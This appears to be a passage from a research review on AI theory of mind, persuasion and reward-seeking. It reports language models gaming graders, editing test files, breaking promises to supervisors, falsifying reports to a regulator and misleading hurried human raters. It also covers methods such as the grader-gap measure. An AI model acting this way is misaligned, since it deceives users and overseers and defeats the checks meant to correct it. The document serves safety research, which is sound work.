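Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative risks. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such simulated minds "mind crime". Because people make plans, a system that predicts them might also develop a part that makes its own plans. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this second problem only slightly more likely. Both risks depend on the system simulating something fairly like a human, which a reward model that outputs a single score may never do.

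### Garrabrant and Shah

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a conversation in which Garrabrant defended the argument to Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind. Garrabrant's main reason for it had changed by then. He thought that with twenty years of work, researchers inspecting a system's internal workings might learn to recognise whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of their distinguishing modelling people to manipulate them from modelling people legitimately. He therefore thought a ban on all thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

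Shah agreed that this kind of oversight gets harder when a system models people, but he was more optimistic. He first replied that the amount of modelling depends mainly on the system's task, and much less on who provides the feedback. A system that learns physics from human feedback may need to know very little about humans, while a system that sells things has to know a lot about them however its developers train it.

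Garrabrant replied that the feedback also matters if people judge how the system reasons. He had in mind methods such as iterated amplification, in which AI systems learn from human experts who have AI helpers. If the experts only mark a physics answer right or wrong, the system learns little about them. If they also judge the steps, it learns something about how people think, because nobody knows how to judge reasoning without relying on human habits. Shah accepted this and said he had started with a stronger claim. He guessed that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a figure he admitted to making up, and a sales or marketing system about 1% more.

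But he also thought this oversight could make systems much safer. Developers who reward only results may end up with a system that gets them by reasoning nobody has checked. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger and compared it to running evolution again to find out how reasoning works. Avoiding human models therefore reduces the risk of manipulation but makes the system's reasoning more alien.

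Shah also argued that a physics system slightly smarter than people probably couldn't deceive them if it knew almost nothing about them. But a far more intelligent one that wanted more resources would have a reason to learn about people, and might do so quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever.

The two men said little about usefulness, but Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded a lot on this point. Human preferences help show which tasks are worth doing, and instructions written without that information usually leave out something people care about. Even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. Some abilities may also be easiest to build by copying how people think. Shah made the related point that any system needs some information about human preferences to do things people like.

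Garrabrant and Shah still disagreed at the end about where researchers should put their effort. Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that systems which don't model people would be much easier to align, and saw a small but real chance that they would be powerful enough to make the world safe. He wasn't sure they carried less risk, but he wanted more work on both approaches because the risks were different and few people were studying them. Shah thought human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed and would not have put resources into the other approach, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Much of the disagreement depended on whether overseers can catch manipulation, and neither man had an experiment that could settle that.

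### Assistants that have already read about people

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that developers should build AI that models people either very well or not at all, and should choose early. They expected that an AI trained in virtual worlds would be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. Developers of general assistants have chosen to train them on human text. As the milk-pitcher experiment showed, even a small model trained this way can track what a character believes, and this ability may be hard to remove afterwards.

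Developers can therefore no longer keep these assistants completely ignorant of people, but they can still limit what a system knows about its own audit. An assistant will learn from almost any large collection of text that people get tired and skim long documents. Developers can try to withhold more specific facts, such as that the reviewers at one company spend two minutes on each report and never open the logs. They can also vary the audit procedure and keep some tests out of training altogether.

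Evaluators can also use checks that don't depend on anyone's impression. A language model that proves theorems has been trained on a great deal of text about people, but it can't use what it learned to persuade a program that verifies each step of a proof. In such cases the audit can be independent even though the model knows a lot about people.

The original proposal is still an option for narrow systems. Shah's example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Go programs can learn entirely by playing against themselves, and Garrabrant suggested that a similar method might work for some mathematics, or for physics inside a simulator. In all these cases a program can generate the problems or check the answers without anyone's approval. But Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to specify a public transport system without modelling people at all.

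A reader commenting on the transcript suggested a compromise, a system with unlimited skill at physical tasks but a five-year-old's understanding of other minds. That understanding would probably still be too advanced, because many five-year-olds already know where Maxi will look for his chocolate. Such a system could therefore represent the false belief of a rater who reads only the final report.

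### Manipulation in a model of buying and selling

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, calls theory of mind "dual-use". Understanding people's goals helps an AI system meet those goals and cooperate, but it is also needed to manipulate and deceive people. As evidence of the benefit, he mentions that GPT-4 showed more theory of mind than earlier models and that people rated its behaviour as better aligned. But GPT-4 differed from those models in many other ways, and Kumar and Garrabrant would distrust people's ratings as evidence about a system that models people.

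Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* summarises research that isolates the effect of theory of mind more cleanly. The games are "mixed-motive" because the players' interests partly conflict. In one, a seller infers from a buyer's behaviour which of two items the buyer prefers. A buyer with theory of mind can predict this inference, so they feign interest in the other item. AIhub's *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), an interview with Alon, gives the example of someone who acts as if they prefer oranges to apples to get a discount.

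A seller with enough theory of mind expects this trick and learns to ignore the buyer's behaviour. Alon measures how much the seller's beliefs change after it watches the buyer, and finds that they change less when the seller expects the trick.

A system in training resembles the buyer, and an evaluator trying to infer its aims resembles the seller. If the evaluator responds as Alon's seller does, the system can no longer mislead the evaluator, but the evaluator also learns nothing from watching it. In the transport example, this would be like knowing that bad designs look good 90% of the time, just as often as good ones. Approval would then leave the probability that a design is good unchanged at 0.1.

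An evaluator can also be too suspicious. Alon found that agents who reason very deeply about others' minds see through bluffs, but also read hidden intentions into random or harmless behaviour, and do worse as a result. An evaluator with this problem would reject honest work or teach an assistant to print needlessly long logs, as in the NumPy example.

Alon's solution is an agent that notices when its predictions about the other player keep failing. It then stops modelling that player and switches to a strategy worked out in advance. In mixed-motive games, the strategy is to stop cooperating permanently, which gives cleverer players a reason not to try to exploit the agent.

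In this research, theory of mind is a cause of manipulation, because agents with more of it behave differently in the same game. But the buyer already has something to gain by hiding its preferences. The model shows what theory of mind adds when interests conflict, not whether a trained assistant's interests would conflict with its evaluator's. The same is probably true of research by Ding and colleagues, which Alon cites as finding that children learn to deceive other children after training in theory of mind.

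### Creating beliefs through actions

A system can also mislead people without saying anything, by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this in simple simulated buildings. A model receives a list of beliefs the characters should end up with, and can move characters and objects. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, it could let him see her go in, send him away and then move her out.

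GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about what the characters would believe, which allows a comparison between modelling beliefs and manipulating them. On tasks that involved false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly 84% of the time but created the beliefs only 34% of the time, while the figures for GPT-5 were 77% and 80%. GPT-5 also created the required beliefs in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed, so the two abilities were only weakly related even within that model. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks in that format.

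All the models and the people were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, but it is only mildly reassuring because the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. Creating a false belief also requires hiding something, which makes the task harder regardless of how honest the model or person is.

The experiment measured whether the models could create these beliefs when instructed to, not whether they were inclined to. The characters also went wherever a model sent them.

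### Persuasion

AI systems are now very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had voted on the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems still moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

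In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude raised it by about 21p, compared with donations after a conversation about something else.

The researchers attribute the advantage mostly to the amount of information the AI systems gave. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

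In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, though one might expect them to be if understanding the listener were the main advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure or vary theory of mind, and a strict word limit leaves less room to adapt an argument to the listener. The results therefore give a good alternative explanation for the AI systems' success but do not rule out theory of mind.

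*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* tests the connection more directly with a game in which a persuader has to get a target to choose a specific one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. Revealing two particular facts would win the target over, but revealing everything would lead the target to choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore has to know what the target already knows and values. The persuader can see this information in half of the games and has to ask for it in the other half.

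The first targets were programs that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and always made the best choice given what they knew. Later targets were people, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own. The persuaders were people or OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Target | Persuader | Success when target's mind was hidden | Success when it was shown |
|---|---|---|---|
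| Program | Person | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Person | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own values | Person | 37% | 54% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

When o3 had to discover a program's knowledge and values for itself, it did no better than revealing facts at random. But it persuaded human targets at least as often as human persuaders did. It gave them a lot of information and asked less than one question per game about what they knew or wanted. This is good evidence that a system can persuade people without first working out what they think, though o3 succeeded partly because human targets often said what they wanted without being asked.

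The two right-hand columns support a different conclusion, that o3 was very good at using information about a target's mind once it had it. The researchers decided which persuaders could see this information, so the difference between the columns comes close to showing cause and effect. Against the programs, the information raised o3's success from 6% to 65%. The effect on people is less certain. The increase for people with assigned values could be chance. The increase for people with their own values rests on only 41 games and is no longer statistically significant if the researchers include games they had excluded. o3's skill at using such information matters for assistants that keep profiles of their users and for systems that know how their evaluators work.

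Persuasion in this game wasn't necessarily harmful. People with assigned values almost never chose worse, by those values, than the program would have with the same information, and in 19% of games they chose better. The test is also dated, since o3 is a 2025 model.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied covert persuasion in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot, which many had set up with their preferences from another assistant. For some participants, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation.

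The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade users, since it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of its users never encountered it. Users whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a long argument. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it.

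Unlike these users, an evaluator of a transport design reads a long document full of claims in favour of the design. That is closer to the conversations in the June experiments, in which people were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An evaluator who has to rely on the document alone could approve a bad design even if the system that wrote the document had no model of evaluators.

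None of these experiments shows that a better theory of mind makes an AI system more inclined to manipulate, and only the policy game varied what a persuader knew about someone's mind. A more direct test would be to weaken a model's ability to represent beliefs, while leaving its knowledge and fluency intact, and then measure whether it became less persuasive.

### Recognising manipulation

One possible reply to Kumar and Garrabrant is that theory of mind helps people and systems recognise manipulation more than it helps them manipulate. There is some reason to think so. A persuader can succeed by making many claims without knowing what the listener thinks, but recognising manipulation usually means asking what the speaker knows and what they want the listener to believe, because the same words can be an honest mistake or a lie.

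The closest support comes from Alon, who reports that high levels of theory of mind help with both designing and detecting deception. He doesn't say that detection benefits more, and his work shows that excessive suspicion has drawbacks too. The people in the June experiments presumably had a normal theory of mind, but it didn't help them notice false claims, for which they needed facts or time to check.

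Some ways of detecting manipulation also need very little theory of mind. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly send it the same prompts and check whether its answers change. Alon's agent protects itself by detecting when its predictions fail, without working out what the other player is thinking. To find out whether better theory of mind helps manipulators more than detectors, researchers would have to give both the same improvement and compare their gains.

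Even if detectors did gain more, that would be a reason to give theory of mind to the evaluator or to a separate program that monitors the assistant, not to give the assistant a better model of the evaluator.

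## Models that learn what their grader rewards

Training may give an assistant a model of its evaluator even if developers choose not to build one in. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores highly, and an assistant can score highly on almost any task by working out what its grader rewards. In 2026 researchers found a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader.

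A high score alone can't show that a system represents its grader, because a system can benefit from a grader's mistakes without doing so. A system can also represent what its grader wants without using that information. Safety researchers worry most about a system that represents what the grader wants and pursues it even when the user wants something else.

### Exploiting a grader without knowing about it

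In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to score points learned to drive in loops, crashing into targets and never finishing the race. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses this example to explain reward-hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Training made looping more likely because it earned points, even though the program had no concept of a reward or a grader.

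Something similar can happen with human raters. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the answers convinced people more often but were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

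Those models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants. They also don't show that the models knew anything about their raters. Some wrong answers happened to be convincing, raters approved of them, and training made similar answers more common. The models may have learned which claims a hurried person won't check, but training would have had this effect even if they hadn't.

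Meinke contrasts reward-hacking with reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Either can occur without the other:

| | Doesn't think about reward | Works out what would earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the designers intended | Solves a programming task as asked | Considers faking the test results, expects a grader to notice, and solves the task properly |
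| Does something else that scores highly | Drives the boat in loops for points | Considers faking the test results, expects a higher score, and fakes them |

The top right case is the hardest to detect. The user gets a working program and the evaluator sees nothing wrong, but the model would have cheated if it had expected the grader to miss the cheating.

### Why a prompt is a poor test

The obvious way to look for reward-seeking is to tell a model that its grader rewards something other than what its user wants, and see which it follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

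More capable models are harder to catch in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper on the same research, reports that GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. In another case, a model chose the users' style because it thought graders would reward that choice. A reward-seeker and a model that cares about users can therefore give the same answer. A model may also disbelieve the prompt, especially if the prompt says that OpenAI's leaders have banned a common type of loop.

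A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it is acting for the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of their transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted for the grader without mentioning it. A model can also discuss its grader at length and then ignore it.

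### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that checks the model's work after release. To measure reward-seeking, the researchers change the model's belief about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. They do this by further training, so that nothing in the prompt reveals the test:

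1. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader may prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A language model turns the description into about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of meetings. Half are about the grader and half about the other party.
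3. The researchers train one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents, much as in pretraining.
4. They train a second copy on documents in which the two parties' preferences are swapped.
5. Both copies receive the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses list comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party wants. If they also described AI models obeying the grader, a copy could imitate those models without caring about the grader.

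The experiments include a second party because early versions, which taught models about one party at a time, gave results that were hard to interpret. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European Union law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began using list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only what its grader likes might assume that users like it too. If the model has also learned that users want the opposite, that assumption can't explain why it does what the grader likes.

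The measure is the grader gap. If f is a feature such as list comprehensions,

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't).

Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative if the model followed users instead, and about zero if it followed neither. A general tendency to use list comprehensions would raise both rates and mostly cancel out.

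To average over different features and tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. In the example, this gives 0.85 − (−0.41), or about 1.25. The conversion gives more weight to changes near 0 or 100%, where rates have little room to move. An increase from 90 to 98% is a log-odds gap of 1.69, while an increase from 50 to 58%, also 8 points, is a gap of 0.32.

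### The change during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, versions saved at different times during training. The training run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law that they expected to matter least. Testing three style choices for each of the six pairs of parties, in both directions, required training 36 new copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

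Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties, but changed comparatively little otherwise. This makes it unlikely that o3 had just become more obedient to any authority it had read about. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them, and concluded that neither could adequately explain the increase.

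The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma. The researchers don't know why. The models may seek reward less in those settings, or they may recall the documents less often.

All of this evidence comes from one training run. Meinke, one of the researchers, thinks that today's models quite generally seek reward. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the increase.

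That was one person's project on a training course, and negative results with this method are hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that if it finds nothing in a new model, the set-up may be the cause. Olmo's training may also have differed from o3's in ways that matter. The increase is well supported for o3, but it isn't yet clear how common it is across models.

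### Honesty that depends on the grader

A preference for loops harms nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had a programming task that it could finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. In about 300 runs for each condition, the copies broke the promise at these rates:

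| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again, what the model believed about the grader had a small effect on its behaviour at the early checkpoint and a large effect at the late one.

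The late checkpoint had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents, so the figure doesn't show that they made it dishonest. It almost stopped breaking the promise when the documents led it to believe that the grader rewards honesty. Those documents also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished, so the model was keeping its word against its developer's supposed wishes. A developer who tested only that copy would have thought it fairly honest.

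After the extra training, the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before in both conditions. The researchers suspect that thousands of documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The gap between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone, and neither rate is a good estimate of how the original model would behave.

### Checking the measure on models with known aims

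Nobody knew in advance whom o3 was trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models trained to please a known party. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other tasks it was right in most cases, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of task. The original gpt-oss-120b had also leaned towards the grader, and the extra training reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

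They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to solve coding problems. The training rewarded any solution that passed its tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. These are their average grader gaps for list comprehensions on short Python problems:

| Model | Original version | After learning to edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
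| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents about the grader's preferences never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to change how it writes lists, so gpt-oss-120b had probably learned something more general about satisfying graders. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less. On the task with the promise, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative, and very uncertain.

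An increase of 53 points is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated one training run five times with a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82 to 86%. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so completely new documents might produce more variation.

### Signs of graders inside the models

Researchers also look for signs of grader awareness, in which a model represents the fact that something will score its work. Evaluation awareness is the related ability to recognise a test, as GPT-5.5 did. Neither shows by itself that a model will do what the grader rewards, because a model may be aware of the grader and still act for other reasons.

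Højmark and colleagues cite two system cards, which are reports that companies publish about new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early training snapshots that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. A monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the sampled episodes.

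Anthropic used probes on Claude Fable 5, the same kind of simple classifier that found information about Noor's beliefs in Mistral-7B. The probes showed that the model internally distinguished training tasks with easily exploited graders from tasks without them, and that this distinction grew during training. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

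But according to the Fable 5 card, suppressing grader awareness mainly reduced certain habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged, and caused no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. In most cases, the awareness seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some, the model seemed to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader. Like the o3 experiments, these results indicate that training can make graders more prominent in a model's processing. They don't measure whether Claude would side with a grader against a user.

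A model's awareness of its graders can still make bad behaviour harder to train away. In a 2025 experiment on training models not to scheme, which Højmark and colleagues cite as preliminary evidence, the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. A model that learns only that a particular grader punishes lying may be less likely to be honest elsewhere than one that has learned not to lie.

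### Knowledge or motive

These results have two possible interpretations. One is that a system's knowledge of what its evaluators look for is dangerous in itself, because their approval is then no longer an independent check on the system. The other is that this knowledge is harmless until the system prioritises approval over helpfulness.

The experiments with gpt-oss-120b support the second reading. The three trained versions learned of the same preferences from the same documents but followed different parties, so knowing what the grader wanted was not enough to make a model do it. The early and late o3 checkpoints also learned from the same documents, though they may not have recalled them equally well.

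Removing an assistant's knowledge of what its grader rewards would also make it less useful. A user who wants to "get rid of the error message" needs an assistant that can tell what people usually mean, and developers design graders to reward that. What the grader rewards and what the user wants are mostly the same, so an assistant that knows a lot about one will know a lot about the other. Suppressing all of this knowledge might prevent reward-seeking, but the assistant could still exploit a grader by accident, as the boat did.

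Even so, the first reading is right that the knowledge makes a bad motive much harder to see.

Most of this knowledge also falls short of theory of mind. The grader in the o3 experiments was a program that gave higher scores to certain code, and a model can represent that as a rule without attributing beliefs to anyone. None of the tests involved a grader with a false belief. Researchers could extend the contrastive method to cover this case by teaching one copy of the file-backup agent that its raters sometimes open the folders and another copy that they never do.

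### What the grader gap can show about motive

The grader gap measures whether a belief about the grader changes what a model does when another party wants the opposite. This causal evidence is stronger than a suspicious sentence in the model's reasoning, but it can't show why the model gives the grader so much weight.

A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, for example because it expects a low score to lead to training that would change it. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives, which look the same as long as a grader is present. They could lead to different behaviour later, because a model that only wanted to protect another goal would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect it. Researchers could test for this difference by teaching two copies of a model the same facts about what the grader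 wants, but teaching only one of them that its scores no longer influence training.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that safety researchers have defined reward-seeking too loosely. The standard case is a model that wants a high reward in its current training episode. Redwood thinks some closely related motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. More innocently, a model may treat the grader as the most reliable guide to what counts as finishing a task, much as a contractor follows the building inspector over the client. Such a model would have a large grader gap even if it had no interest in reward itself.

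The gap also depends on which parties the experiment includes. A model that sides with the grader against users might follow something else that the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. The method also works only if the model accepts the documents as true. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will last, since more capable models may notice that their beliefs have been altered.

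### Training choices that might separate the two

Developers usually correct a misleading shortcut by making training more varied. One program learned to run to the right through a game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on the right. If developers move the coin around during training, that shortcut stops working. But a system that works out what its grader rewards would go to the coin wherever it was placed. It would score as well as a system whose goal was the coin itself, so their training scores would not distinguish them.

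More varied training may even make models more likely to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

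Training on varied tasks can favour reasoning about the grader over habits that work on only one kind of task. Suppose training has 1,000 tasks, and a habit gets stronger each time it is rewarded. If all the tasks are of one kind, a habit that works only on that kind can be rewarded 1,000 times, as often as reasoning about the grader. If there are 100 kinds with ten tasks each, a specialised habit can be rewarded only ten times, while reasoning about the grader can still be rewarded 1,000 times.

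*Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model. Even if a model is very unlikely to reason about reward at first, enough variety can make such reasoning dominate by the end of training. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log graph, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability has to be offset by multiplying the variety by about the same factor each time.

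Reasoning about what the user wants also works on every kind of task, so variety should strengthen that habit too. The two habits earn the same reward until the grader and the user disagree, and then pursuing the grader's approval earns more. This is a reason to reduce those disagreements, either with better tests or with a training procedure that corrects for the evaluator's mistaken beliefs. Better grading reduces the extra reward for pursuing the grader's approval, but it can't by itself reverse a motive the model has already acquired, because both motives would then earn full reward.

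Developers can also change what a model learns from taking a shortcut. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it is allowed to take the shortcut. A model that takes it is then following instructions, so the reward doesn't teach it to defy its developers. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy, since it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other situations.

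Developers could also try to reinforce good motives directly. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a model's character can change substantially during reinforcement learning, because rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning achieves them. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more broadly. This result is encouraging, but a reward-seeker would also learn to display those traits if a grader scored them. Comparing the grader gap before and after such training would help show whether the motive had changed.

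Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the gap during training as an early warning. A sudden increase could mean that the grader is rewarding something the model recognises as unintended. Developers would have to avoid training the model to produce a small gap, since that would make the gap another target for it to satisfy.

The version of gpt-oss-120b that was meant to please users is the most direct attempt so far to change a model's motive without removing its knowledge of what the grader wants. The researchers put the model in workspaces where documents described conflicting wishes of the grader, the users and the leadership, and told it to act for the users. They kept only the runs in which it did so, removed the instruction from its reasoning, and trained the model to imitate these runs. The model therefore practised recognising what the grader wanted and doing something else. The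 new version sided with users more often than the original, and its remaining preference for the grader shrank as the researchers made the examples more varied and trained on them for longer.
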